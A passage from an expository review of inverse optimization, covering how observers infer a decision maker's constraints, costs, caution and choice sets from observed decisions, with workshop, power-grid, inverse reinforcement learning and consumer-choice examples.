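| (3,0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (3,1.5) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| (0,3.5) | 3.9 | 0.5 | 4 |

The predictability loss is the same for the first two plans, so it doesn't show whether the region looks too large or too small. The two allowances do show this, but they combine amounts of furniture with amounts of money, so measuring profits in cents instead of dollars would make the excess cost count for much more.

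The losses also differ when two plans are nearly tied. If a table earns 1.01 and a chair earns 1, the best plan is (3,1), but (1,3) earns only 0.02 less. A workshop that makes (1,3) has a suboptimality loss of 0.02 and a predictability loss of 2.83.

Ren and colleagues prove that each loss is zero exactly when the decision is optimal in the fitted problem. If the predictability loss is zero, x̂ itself meets both conditions, so it is feasible and its objective value is no higher than that of the best feasible decision. It is therefore optimal. Conversely, an optimal decision meets both conditions, so its predictability loss is zero. The same argument works for the suboptimality loss when both allowances are zero.

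If the best region in the observer's chosen family still has some loss, no region in that family explains every decision exactly. The family may be too simple or the data may be noisy, and the observer can't tell which from the size of the loss alone.

Averaging over many days limits the effect of one bad record. Suppose the records show the workshop making (3,1) on 99 days and (3,1.5) on one. Setting the labour limit to the highest recorded use would give 4.5 and make the other 99 decisions look like mistakes. Minimizing the average distance gives a limit of 4 and treats the odd day as noise. Minimizing the average squared distance gives 4.005.

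### Building the region from a simple set

Ren and colleagues assume that the observer knows the costs, which are linear, and the conditions s on each day. They describe the unknown region as a transformed copy of a simple set Z:

x = A(s)z + b(s), with z in Z.

The matrix A(s) can stretch, rotate or flatten the simple set Z, and the vector b(s) shifts it. Both can change linearly with the conditions. A convenient choice for Z is the set of p nonnegative weights that add up to 1, because the region then consists of all weighted averages of p points. For the workshop, the five corners of the pentagon are enough. A decision in this region is optimal if it costs no more than any of the p points.

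The observer knows neither the matrix nor the weights behind each decision, so the fitting problem again involves products of unknowns. The algorithm first holds the matrix fixed and solves a convex problem for everything else, including the weights and the distance each decision has to move. The dual variables of that problem show how a small change in the matrix would affect the loss. The algorithm uses them to adjust the matrix to reduce the loss, then repeats both steps. The loss never increases, but the algorithm can stop at a region that is only locally best.

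This happened often with the predictability loss. The researchers therefore allowed small violations of the equations that contain the matrix and penalized them, doubling the penalty whenever the violations stopped shrinking much. In a noise-free test where the lowest possible loss was zero, the plain algorithm stopped at an average of 1.90 for the predictability loss and 0.03 for the suboptimality loss. With the penalties, both averages were below 0.001.

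Simpler regions are easier to fit. If the observer allows only one overall scale and a shift, as with the prototype building, the whole problem is convex.

### A jump that a quadratic cost can't reproduce

In the earlier example of two generators with unit costs s and 1 − s, the cheapest way to meet one unit of demand jumps from (1,0) to (0,1) as s passes one half. To represent this, Ren and colleagues take Z to be all pairs of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, with the identity as the matrix and a shift of zero. The region is then the line segment between (1,0) and (0,1), and the known costs determine which end is best.

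The alternative is to ignore the demand constraint and learn a cost of the form xᵀQx + xᵀAs. Its minimum is where the gradient is zero, at x = −½Q⁻¹As, so the predicted output is linear in s whatever Q and A are. Even with a constant term, the straight line that best fits the true output of the first generator, for values of s spread evenly from 0 to 1, is

x₁ = 1.25 − 1.5s.

At s = 0.4, this predicts 0.65 units from the first generator and 0.35 from the second. The plan meets demand but costs 0.47, while running only the first generator costs 0.40.

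The comparison is a little unfair to cost learning, because an observer who already knew the demand constraint could reproduce the jump by learning two linear costs. The example shows what goes wrong when the observer leaves out an important constraint and tries to compensate with a more complicated cost.

### Tests with known answers

The researchers first tried to recover a diamond-shaped region in two dimensions from its optimal decisions at random costs. They knew its shape but not its size or position. Without noise, every loss was zero. They then added random noise to the decisions and fitted the region using the predictability loss:

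| Decisions used for fitting | Loss on noisy test decisions | Loss judged by the true problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0 |

A real observer sees only the middle column, which hardly changes even as the fitted region becomes correct. A mismatch that persists with more data may therefore be only noise. The suboptimality loss did worse, with a true predictability loss of 0.07 after 1,000 decisions. One likely reason is that noise often pushes a decision sideways out of a corner without changing its objective value, and a slightly larger region makes such decisions appear less infeasible.

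A five-dimensional version of the diamond has ten corners, but all the costs were positive, so only five of the corners could be optimal. A model with four points had a test loss of about 1, and one with five points had a loss of zero. The test didn't cover the other five corners. If some costs became negative, the true decisions would move to corners that the five-point region doesn't have.

### Two power-system applications

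The first application was a simulated grid with five regions, three power plants and five lines. The observer knew the costs and demands and saw how much each plant generated, but didn't know the constraints or see the flows on the lines. Ren and colleagues used 100 decisions for fitting and 200 for testing. The results for models fitted with the predictability loss were:

| Method | Predictability loss | Suboptimality loss judged by the true problem | Time |
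|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating algorithm, 3 points | 3.20 | 0.83 | 569 s |
| Alternating algorithm, 6 points | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1,160 s |
| Alternating algorithm, 9 points | 1.58 | 0.69 | 592 s |
| Scale and shift only | 3.36 | 0.34 | 0.3 s |
| General-purpose solver, 9 points | 6.66 | 0.77 | 1,800 s (time limit) |
| Quadratic cost | 2.58 | 0.63 | 2.5 s |

The alternating algorithm was much better than the general-purpose solver, and more points made its forecasts more accurate. But the paper's conclusion that learning a quadratic cost is significantly inferior is too strong. The quadratic cost had a lower predictability loss than the three-point region, and on the true suboptimality loss it was slightly better than the nine-point region too. It did far worse only when the recorded decisions were evaluated with the learned model, scoring 2.56 against 0.05 for the nine-point region.

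A second test used a standard grid with 14 places, where the alternating algorithm with two points had a predictability loss of 0.43. The results for the quadratic cost are identical to those on the smaller grid, including the running time of 2.54 seconds. They seem to have been copied from the first test, so they are not a useful baseline for the second.

In the other application, the observer knew the capacities and the locations of the plants and the demand, but not which places had lines between them. The researchers gave each of the ten possible lines among the five places a yes-or-no variable and solved a mixed-integer linear program in 23.5 seconds. They estimated that an earlier method, which checks all 1,024 combinations, would take about 45 minutes.

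The recovered grid explained all 100 decisions with zero loss, but it had only four lines, while the true grid had five. When the observer can't see the flows, different grids can fit the same generation data, so more decisions of the same kind might not reveal the missing line. Measured flows would help, as would data from days when demand pushes the lines to capacity.

Ren and colleagues list three limitations. Their method needs known linear objectives and mostly relies on local search, and it isn't clear how the choice of simple set affects the behaviour the model can reproduce.

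### Inferring a reserve

If the workshop always keeps half a unit of labour in reserve, fitting a region to its decisions gives a labour limit of 3.5. That limit is good enough for forecasting what the workshop will make, but misleading for a customer with an emergency order. The observer has to include the reserve in the forward problem to separate it from the actual limit.

Chan and Kaw do this with *robust optimization*, in which a decision has to satisfy every constraint for all the values that uncertain coefficients might take. If a table might need up to α₁ extra units of labour and a chair up to α₂, the workshop's labour constraint becomes

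(1 + α₁)x₁ + (1 + α₂)x₂ ≤ 4.

The observer knows the usual coefficients and the limit, and tries to infer α₁ and α₂. If the workshop makes (3,0.5) at profits (3,2), the worst case must use up all the labour:

3α₁ + 0.5α₂ = 0.5.

The workshop may be worried that tables will take a sixth longer, that chairs will take twice as long, or that everything will take a seventh longer. One decision isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, so Chan and Kaw choose the values closest to a prior guess. If the guess is zero and the observer minimizes the total change, only tables are found to be uncertain, because the workshop makes more tables than chairs and so a smaller change per table is enough.

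As in their other models, Chan and Kaw leave the costs free. They prove that any decision that satisfies the usual constraints can then be optimal for some amount of uncertainty, as long as an uncertain coefficient applies to something the decision maker does. A reserve can therefore explain any decision inside the region, which makes the explanation hard to refute, but it can't explain a decision outside the region, because guarding against uncertainty only rules out more decisions.

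A second version of the model starts from known ranges and infers how many coefficients the decision maker expects to reach their worst values at once. Suppose any piece of furniture might take up to 25% more labour. If all three tables took the full 25% more, they would need an extra 0.75 units. The workshop's reserve of 0.5 covers two-thirds of that, so the inferred number is 2/3. This version doesn't always have an answer, because a decision may leave more slack than the worst case would use.

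Both versions are tractable, needing at most two convex problems per constraint, but they can explain the same caution differently. In Chan and Kaw's examples, the decision (−2,6) leaves a slack of 8 in the constraint −2x₁ − x₂ ≥ −10. The first version explains this slack with ranges of 1 on both coefficients, since 2 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 8. The second assumes ranges of 2 on the x₁ coefficient and 1 on the x₂ coefficient, and infers that one and a half coefficients reach their worst values, since 6 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 2 = 8. Both versions infer the same costs.

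### Inferring distrust of the data

A decision maker may also have data on an uncertain quantity but not fully trust it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure this distrust by a radius ε, which is larger for a more cautious decision maker. The decision maker guards against every probability distribution within distance ε of the past data. Distance here is the amount of probability that has to move to get from one distribution to the other, multiplied by how far it moves.

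For example, suppose the workshop's labour varies because workers fall ill, and the workshop wants to plan to use no more labour than it has on average over the worst tenth of days. In its past data, that average is 3.8 units. If it trusted the data, it would plan to use 3.8 units. If it plans to use only 3.5, it is allowing for the worst tenth of days to be 0.3 units worse than in the data. Moving a tenth of the probability by 0.3 gives a distance of 0.1 × 0.3, so ε = 0.03.

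Li and colleagues infer the radius from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions and choose the largest one that fits, up to a cap set by the observer. They give two conditions for exact recovery. The risk constraint must be active, and the radius must not be so large that it already includes every possible distribution, since increasing it further would then change nothing. If the inferred radius equals the cap, the method has probably failed.

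On a small test grid, the method exactly recovered radii from 0 to 0.2. At about 0.4, where the set included every possible distribution, it returned the cap of 100. It also failed when the researchers tripled line capacity, which left the risk constraint slack, and when they provided 15 or fewer past samples.

They then used a model of the New York grid with 11 zones and 335 generators, and recovered the correct radius in all 48 hourly tests. But they had generated the decisions themselves, using the same forward problem and a radius they chose. The tests therefore show that the calculation works on a grid of realistic size, not that New York's operator behaves this way. The paper acknowledges that grid operators don't yet use this kind of optimization widely.

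When one decision maker has made several decisions, Li and colleagues recommend using the smallest inferred radius. A decision that leaves the risk constraint slack is consistent with more caution than the decision maker has, so the larger radii are probably overestimates.

### Telling caution from error and from a tighter limit

The main objection to inferring caution is that the inference is only as reliable as the observer's knowledge of everything else. Li and colleagues assume that the observer knows the other constraints, the costs and the past data, and that the decision was exactly optimal. If the rival believes that the workshop has four units of labour when it has only 3.5, the rival will infer a reserve that doesn't exist. A simple mistake by the workshop could lead the rival to the same conclusion.

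Repeated observations help to identify mistakes. If the profits stay at (3,2) and the workshop makes (3,1) on most days, then (3,0.5) was probably an error, in the decision or in the record. When the region is known, *Pooled Inverse Optimization* uses such repetition by assigning all the noisy records of one problem to the same corner. Repetition doesn't help with habitual mistakes, because a workshop that miscalculates in the same way every day looks just like one with a lower limit. Errors are easier to avoid when observers can generate the decisions themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest computing expert decisions offline, with high-quality methods that may be too slow for real-time use.

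A change in profits can separate some of the remaining explanations. Suppose the workshop made (3,0.5) at profits (3,2), and the profits change to (2,3):

| Explanation of the first decision | Best plan at the new profits |
|---|---|
| One-off mistake, with four units of labour | (1,3) |
| Only 3.5 units of labour | (0.5,3) |
| Chairs might take twice as long | (3,0.5) |
| Tables might take a sixth longer | (0.86,3) |
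| Everything might take a seventh longer | (0.5,3) |

Two of the explanations, caution and a shortage of workers, predict the same plan whatever the profits are. A cautious workshop that allows for each piece taking a seventh longer has the constraint (8/7)(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 4. This is the same as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.5, the constraint for a workshop with only 3.5 units of labour.

To tell a cautious workshop from one with only 3.5 units of labour, the rival needs to see something other than plans made under the same uncertainty. If the workshop learned in advance exactly how long each piece would take, a cautious one could make more furniture, but one with 3.5 units could not. The rival could also check how much labour is left over on a day when the work takes the usual time. A cautious workshop will have half a unit left, and one with only 3.5 units will have none.

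## Why costs and constraints cannot both be read from the same choices

The rival in the last example knew the workshop's profits and still couldn't always tell caution from a shortage of labour. Inferring both the profits and the limits from the same decisions is much harder, because for any observed decision and any nonzero cost vector, a single constraint can make the decision optimal.

The proof is short. Take any decision x̂ and any nonzero costs c, and let the only constraint be

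c·x ≥ c·x̂.

The decision x̂ satisfies this constraint and no cheaper decision does, so x̂ is optimal. The constraint defines the half-space that Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh use when the costs are known. But the argument works for every nonzero c, including the negative of the true costs. The workshop might lose money on every piece of furniture and make (3,1) only because a contract requires at least that much.

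The observer can also add any other constraints that x̂ satisfies, because x̂ remains optimal when other options are removed. If x̂ is the only feasible decision left, every cost vector fits. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh warn that fitting a region to a single observation can produce such a single-point region.

The larger the feasible region, the fewer costs fit a given decision. With the pentagon as the region, the decision (3,1) fits a range of profits, including (3,2) and (5,1). If labour is the only limit, (3,1) fits only when tables and chairs earn the same profit. So what an observer can infer about costs from a choice depends on which alternatives the decision maker had, and the observer doesn't know those either.

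### Three accounts of the same plan

Here are three explanations of the plan (3,1), with what each predicts if the workshop gets a fourth table top, or if the profits change to (2,3):

| Account | Profits | Limits | Plan with a fourth table top | Plan at profits (2,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three limits | (3,2) | 3 tables, 3 chairs, 4 pieces in total | (4,0) | (1,3) |
| Tables only | (1,0) | 3 tables | 4 tables and any number of chairs | 3 tables and unlimited chairs |
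| Total only | (1,1) | 4 pieces in total | Any four pieces | (0,4) |

A supplier of table tops would care which account is right, because another top is worth something to the workshop under the first two but nothing under the third.

Under the last two accounts, (3,1) is only tied for best. The observer could rule them out by requiring the observed plan to be strictly better than every other, but some false accounts would remain. For example, with limits of three tables and one chair, (3,1) is the only best plan at any positive profits.

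A second decision doesn't reveal the workshop's limits if its profits are still unknown. Suppose the workshop makes (1,3) the next day. The profits may have changed from (3,2) to (2,3) while the limits stayed the same, or the limits may have changed from three tables and one chair to one table and three chairs while the profits stayed at (3,2). It's also possible that nothing changed, because every piece earns the same profit and any four pieces earn the same total. Economists have a similar problem interpreting shoppers' choices when they can't see which products were available.

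### When the ambiguity matters

Some of these differences are harmless. The constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8 allow the same plans, and Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh remove such duplicates by fixing the size of each coefficient vector. A limit of ten tables has no effect while the workshop has only three tops, though it could matter if the workshop had more than ten. Profits of (6,4) lead to the same plans as profits of (3,2) but double the shadow prices, so the difference matters to someone who wants to know how much the workshop would pay for another top.

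Whether an ambiguity matters therefore depends on the question. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) uses this idea to test whether a decision that was optimal under old conditions is still good enough under new ones. The feasible region is known but the decision maker's preferences are not, and many preferences may explain the original decision. Under each of these preferences, the test considers how much the decision now loses compared with the best alternative. If even the largest loss is within a chosen tolerance, the decision can stay. If even the smallest loss is above the tolerance, the decision needs updating. Otherwise the data are not enough to tell.

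In one example with six possible decisions, the preferences that explain the chosen one make up 40.6% of all possible preferences. The tolerance is 0.005, or 2% of the chosen decision's original expected cost.

| Change in conditions | Smallest and largest loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Costs vary more, with the same averages | 0 and 0 | Keep the decision |
| The chosen decision costs 25% more | 0 and 0.088 | Cannot tell |
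| The chosen decision costs 95% more | 0.084 and 0.335 | Update the decision |

The observer gets a definite answer in two of the three cases without learning the preferences. In the middle case, more data about the new conditions wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the decision maker's preferences. Decisions made with the same preferences in other settings could narrow the range.

The same test works when the limits are also unknown. If a tax took 10% of all the workshop's profits, (3,1) would still be a best plan under every account that fits. If the workshop doubled all its limits, (6,2) would be a best plan under every such account, because doubling every feasible plan doesn't change how the plans rank. But the accounts disagree about the value of one more table top, so we can't answer the supplier's question from the decision (3,1).

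### Fitting costs and limits together

An observer who knows the coefficients can still write down a joint problem for the costs and limits. Chan and colleagues give it as a mixed-integer program, with the same 0-or-1 variables as in the search for limits alone. Given prior guesses ĉ and b̂, it is to

minimize ‖(c, b) − (ĉ, b̂)‖

subject to the earlier conditions on each zᵢ,

aᵢ·x̂ ≤ bᵢ and yᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,

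c + y₁a₁ + … + yₘaₘ = 0, where c is now unknown too.

The conditions alone allow many answers, because the observer can make any set of constraints active, give them any nonnegative multipliers, and compute costs that make x̂ optimal. The answer is then the one whose costs and limits are closest to the guess, as the first line requires.

Suppose the observer sees (3,1) and has guessed profits of $2 per table and $3 per chair, with limits of 3 tables, 3 chairs and 4 pieces in total. At those profits the workshop should have made (1,3), so the guess doesn't fit. Making the two profits equal would fix this with a total change of 1. Lowering the chair limit from 3 to 1 would also fix it, with a total change of 2. If the program minimizes the total change, it alters the profits.

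Now suppose the observer records the same profits in dimes, as 20 and 30. Making them equal takes a change of 10, so the program lowers the chair limit instead. Although the workshop's decision is the same and only the units have changed, the two answers imply different values for another chair seat. It is worth nothing if the profits are equal, and a dollar if the chair limit is 1.

The observer can correct for units by weighting the changes, but then has to decide how large an error in chairs is as bad as an error of one dollar. If the original guess already fits the observed choices, the program returns it unchanged, even if it is very wrong.

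Researchers in robotics use similar programs. If the costs are unknown too, the only condition that changes is the equation containing the gradient of the cost, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020). The joint problem is easy to state, but it usually has far too many solutions.

### Known limits can still hide the rewards

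*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the difficulty remains even when the observer knows every constraint. In its setting, a decision maker moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring those rewards, which are negative costs, from behaviour.

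Even without constraints, many rewards produce the same behaviour. One reason is *potential shaping*. Pick any number η(s) for each state s, and add

η(s) − γ·(the expected value of η in the next state)

to the reward for every action in s, where γ is the discount applied to rewards one step later. Apart from discounting, this works like a deposit that the decision maker pays on entering a state and gets back on leaving it. Over a whole run the deposits cancel, and the total changes only by the value of η in the starting state, which no action can affect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards for events that never happen under the observed behaviour are also free to vary.

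Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that each active constraint makes the set of fitting rewards larger still. Let ψᵢ list how much each action in each state uses up constraint i. If a reward fits the behaviour, so does that reward plus

y₁ψ₁ + … + yₘψₘ, with yᵢ ≥ 0 for active constraints and yᵢ = 0 for slack ones.

The vectors ψᵢ are the gradients of the constraints, which in the workshop example are the coefficients aᵢ. However much the profit on tables rises, (3,1) remains optimal because the workshop has already run out of table tops.

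Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. The decision maker values a little randomness as well as reward. Without a constraint, it would choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, and so take the second action 88% of the time. A constraint caps this at 75%, so the observer sees a split of 25% and 75%.

An observer who ignores the cap would conclude that the second action's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10, since that difference makes it three times as likely. An observer who knows about the cap learns only that the difference is at least 1.10, because a larger one would have pushed the decision maker against the same cap. These rewards give very different predictions if someone removes the cap:

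| Extra reward for the second action | How often it occurs with the cap | How often it occurs without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 99% |

The naive estimate of 1.10 is below the true difference of 2 by 0.90, the shadow price of the cap. In general, ignoring the constraints gives a reward with their shadow prices subtracted. This reward can reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly and still be wrong once the limits change. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, similarly warns that a learned reward can absorb constraints the model leaves out.

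Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also work out when a learned reward carries over to new conditions. It must equal the true reward, apart from a constant, to give the right behaviour under every possible limit and every small change in how actions move the decision maker between states. The reward can't be identified this precisely from the data without some restriction on the possible rewards. One possible restriction is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as distance and time. This works if potential shaping and the constraint gradients can't produce any nonzero combination of the features.

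No such restriction works in the two-action example. With a single state, shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, and the constraint gradient changes only the second reward. Together, these two changes can produce any pair of rewards.

### Known costs that vary

An observer who knows that the profits are (3,2) can rule out the second and third accounts of the workshop's plan. In the earlier example, where the observer also knew the coefficients, two days with different known profits were enough to determine all three limits.

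This works only if the costs are right. Suppose the observer mixes up the columns and believes the profits were (2,3) on the day the workshop made (3,1). A chair then seems to earn more than a table, and the observer can explain the choice only by a chair limit of 1, which doesn't exist. The same happens if the workshop has an unrecorded reason to avoid chairs, such as a buyer who pays late.

The costs also have to change independently of the limits. If the profit on tables goes up because table tops are scarce, the price and the limit change on the same day, and the observer may combine evidence from two different feasible regions. Price data also can't identify a constraint that never affects a decision, however much of it there is.

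Even recent methods rely heavily on knowing the reward. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) looks for movements close to a robot's demonstration that would have earned more reward, and treats them as evidence of what the robot couldn't do. Its main method takes the reward as known. It has to, because if the reward were wrong, a permitted movement could appear to earn more than the demonstration and be mistaken for a forbidden one.

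An observer who knows that the costs vary but not what they are can infer much less. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the inner bound that the demonstrations give and proves that anything outside it could be unsafe under some rewards and constraints that explain all the demonstrations. The observer therefore has an inner bound but no outer bound.

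If every demonstration is optimal, the rewards are linear and new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, the chance of losing reward by staying inside the inner bound shrinks towards zero as the number of demonstrations grows. But this may take very many demonstrations, because the number of corners of the true region can grow quickly with the number of dimensions.

### Constraints shared across tasks

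A cook who makes toast and then washes up has a different goal each time but avoids breaking plates during both tasks. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) take the reward for each task as known and look for one shared constraint that explains the behaviour in all of them. They point out that a learner given only one task may forbid everything the expert didn't do.

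One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten routes to complete. A model trained on one route inferred walls that would have blocked more than half of the routes. A model trained on all ten approximately recovered the real walls.

Recovering the constraint exactly takes much more. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be done with as many different optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action. Every expert must give up some reward because of the constraint, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, that means 400 experts.

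Exact recovery of the constraint is arguably the wrong goal in most cases. If new tasks resemble the old ones, a learner can be nearly as safe as the experts on average without knowing the constraint everywhere, because most tasks give it no reason to visit most places. This guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of task that sends the learner somewhere unfamiliar.

The assumption can also be false. If an observer pools the diets of people with different allergies, any food that one person eats will look safe for everybody.

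Lindner and colleagues prove that, even when the rewards are known, there may be no single penalty that has the same effect as a constraint shared across different rewards. The two-action example gives a sense of why. A penalty of 0.90 has the same effect as the cap when the second action's extra reward is 2, but the penalty has to be 1.90 when the extra reward is 3. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a constraint still rules out a state when the rewards change, while a penalty may not.

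### Observed shadow prices

Shadow prices are probably the best evidence on this list, because they bear on both unknowns. Suppose somebody publishes the workshop's prices of 1 for table tops, 0 for chair seats and 2 for labour. If the observer knows the coefficients, the profits follow directly:

1·(1,0) + 0·(0,1) + 2·(1,1) = (3,2).

The plan (3,1) also gives the limits on tops and labour, 3 and 4, because both have positive prices. The other two accounts would have produced different prices. In the two-action example, adding the cap's shadow price of 0.90 to the naive estimate of 1.10 gives the true difference of 2.

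The chair limit remains unknown because its shadow price is zero. If the coefficients are also unknown, the observer needs data as rich as those from the Midcontinent market. Most decision makers never calculate shadow prices, let alone publish them, so this evidence is mainly available where a computer clears a market. A person planning dinner might be able to say what they would pay for another hour in the kitchen, but that answer would have the usual problems of survey data.

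### Priors

A prior guess always produces an answer, which makes it both appealing and risky. It is most useful when it is based on evidence other than the observed choices. For example, a rival who has seen the workshop's payroll has good reason to believe that the workshop has four units of labour, and can use that belief to help infer the profits.

But data can't correct a prior about something they don't bear on. Suppose the rival thinks the three-limit account is four times as likely as an account with limits of three tables and one chair. At profits of (3,2), both accounts predict (3,1) every day, so after a thousand such days the rival should still think the first account is four times as likely. One day with profits of (2,3) would distinguish them, because the first account then predicts (1,3) and the second still predicts (3,1).

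### A preference for few constraints

Choosing the explanation with the fewest constraints favours the single-limit accounts over the true account, which has three, because one half-space can always explain one decision. Even when the profits are known, the simplest explanation of (3,1) is the artificial face 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11 from the earlier example. Preferring simpler explanations is still often sensible, and it does remove constraints that play no part in the decisions.

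A version of this idea is common in reinforcement learning. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm that adds as few constraints as possible to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, extend the approach to experts who share constraints but have different preferences, and infer those preferences along with the constraints. Their algorithm adds one forbidden state at a time and stops when the next one would improve the average log-likelihood by no more than a chosen threshold.

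The choice of threshold can determine whether the algorithm infers a constraint. Suppose two routes are equally good under the current estimate of the reward, and an expert always takes the left one. If both routes are open, the model gives each trip a probability of one half. If the right route is forbidden, the probability rises to 1, and the log-likelihood improves by ln 2, about 0.69, per trip. Shah and colleagues cite a usual range of 0.01 to 2 for the threshold. The algorithm would forbid the right route at a threshold of 0.5 but leave it open at 2. Yet the expert may just dislike the right route. If its reward were lower by 5, the expert would take the left route more than 99% of the time without any constraint.

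Shah and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with grass, rocks and impassable water. Half of the simulated experts preferred grass and half preferred rocks. In an example with 20 recorded paths, the algorithm found the water but also marked several ordinary tiles that nobody had visited as forbidden. Over 50 repeated tests at a threshold of 0.05, it found about 95% of the forbidden tiles on average, and about 13% of the tiles it marked were open. Allowing for two kinds of expert instead of one improved these figures by only one or two percentage points.

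False alarms became less common with more demonstrations, but more demonstrations help only if the experts visit new places. If neither group has a reason to cross a particular tile, it will stay unvisited, and whether the algorithm treats it as a wall will depend on the threshold.

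## Unavailable options and unwanted options in economic choice

An economist may know from a shop's records which chocolate bar a shopper bought, but not which bars were on the shelf or which ones the shopper noticed. The options now form a short list instead of a region with faces, and the economist wants to know which of them the shopper could have picked.

A person's *choice set* contains the options they could have picked, and their *consideration set* contains the options they thought about. A hospital that a patient's doctor never offered is outside the patient's choice set. A computer that a buyer has never heard of is outside the buyer's consideration set, even if every shop sells it. Of the two, only choosing the hospital would break a constraint. The difference matters to a seller because restocking helps when a product is out of stock, advertising helps when buyers overlook it,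 and neither helps when they dislike it. But sales records can look the same in all three cases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) uses one model for both unavailability and inattention.

### A canteen with two dishes

The usual starting point is a 1977 model by the economist Charles Manski, in which a person first gets a set C of options and then picks one of them. The probability of picking option j is

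P(j) = the sum, over all sets C, of P(C) × P(j given C).

Swait and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *Incorporating random constraints in discrete models of choice set generation*, developed versions in which random constraints determine the set.

Suppose a canteen sells soup and pie. Soup never runs out but pie sometimes does, and 40% of diners buy pie. If availability is unrelated to taste, the formula says that the share of diners who could buy pie, times the share who prefer it, is 0.4. Many pairs fit:

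| Diners who could buy pie | Diners who prefer pie | Diners who buy pie | Pie buyers if it never ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The sales show only that at least 40% of diners could buy pie and at least 40% preferred it. A cook deciding whether to bake more pies needs to know which row is right, and a longer record of the same sales won't help. Sales would also be the same if pie never ran out but some diners didn't notice it.

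Barseghyan and colleagues describe how researchers have used other evidence, such as stock records from vending machines or surveys of which brands people know. Researchers can also find something that affects only one of the two stages. In a study of computer sales, Michelle Goeree assumed that advertising affects which computers people know about but not how much they like them. This is debatable, because an advertisement may also make a computer more appealing.

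The number of possible sets is another difficulty. Ten options have 1,023 non-empty subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so researchers usually have to make assumptions about how the sets form.

### Assuming that everything was available

The most common approach is to assume that everyone chose from the full list, or from some known part of it. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain what goes wrong in the *logit* model, in which the probability of choosing option j is

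e^(Vⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(Vₖ) over every option k in the set,

where Vⱼ is the part of the option's appeal that depends on features the analyst can observe. If the analyst includes an unavailable option in the sum, the model treats it as one that the person rejected.

Leaving out an available option does much less harm than including an unavailable one. In a logit model, the odds of choosing soup over pie don't depend on whether salad is also available, so the analyst can ignore salad and still learn from the choice between soup and pie. This works as long as the rule for leaving options out doesn't depend on which of the remaining options the person chose.

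Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from at most five options. The true weight on an option's observed feature was 2. They then estimated the weight as if everyone always had all five options:

| What people could choose from | Average error in the weight |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all five options | 0.005 |
| 10% of people lacked one option | −0.22 |
| 30% lacked one option | −0.53 |
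| 50% lacked one option | −0.72 |
| 30% lacked three options | −1.14 |

The estimates are too low because people who couldn't get the best option look as though they didn't care much about the feature.

One remedy is to use only options that the same person has chosen at other times. If the person's choice set hasn't changed, those options must be in it. The same reasoning gives an inner bound on a feasible region. Crawford and colleagues tried this on chocolate bar purchases. The average price coefficient was −1.74 with the full list of bars and −0.60 with only the bars each person had bought in the previous 12 months. In this case the full list made buyers look more sensitive to price, possibly because the model treats expensive bars that people never noticed as bars they rejected.

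Those figures come from Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, which corrects a mistake in their original method that Guevara (2022) pointed out in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*. Suppose somebody buys bar 1 and then bar 2. One version of the original method compared this with every possible sequence of the two bars, including bar 1 twice. But if the person had bought bar 1 twice, the analyst's set would have contained only bar 1, so the comparison depended on the choice itself. The corrected version compares the purchases only with bar 2 followed by bar 1. The conclusions about chocolate stayed much the same.

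### Choices that change when an option disappears

An observer who knows which options were available may still not know which ones the person noticed. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show that this can sometimes be inferred from choices across several menus. They assume that a person has a fixed ranking of all the options, considers some of the options on each menu, and picks the best of those. They also assume that removing an option the person hadn't considered doesn't change which other options the person considers.

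Suppose a diner chooses soup from a menu of soup, pie and salad, but switches to salad when the pie is removed. If the diner hadn't considered the pie, removing it would not have changed which dishes the diner considered or chose. So the diner must have considered the pie and, having chosen soup over it, must prefer soup to pie.

But this doesn't show where the salad ranks. If the same diner picks soup over pie, and pie over salad, at least two explanations fit:

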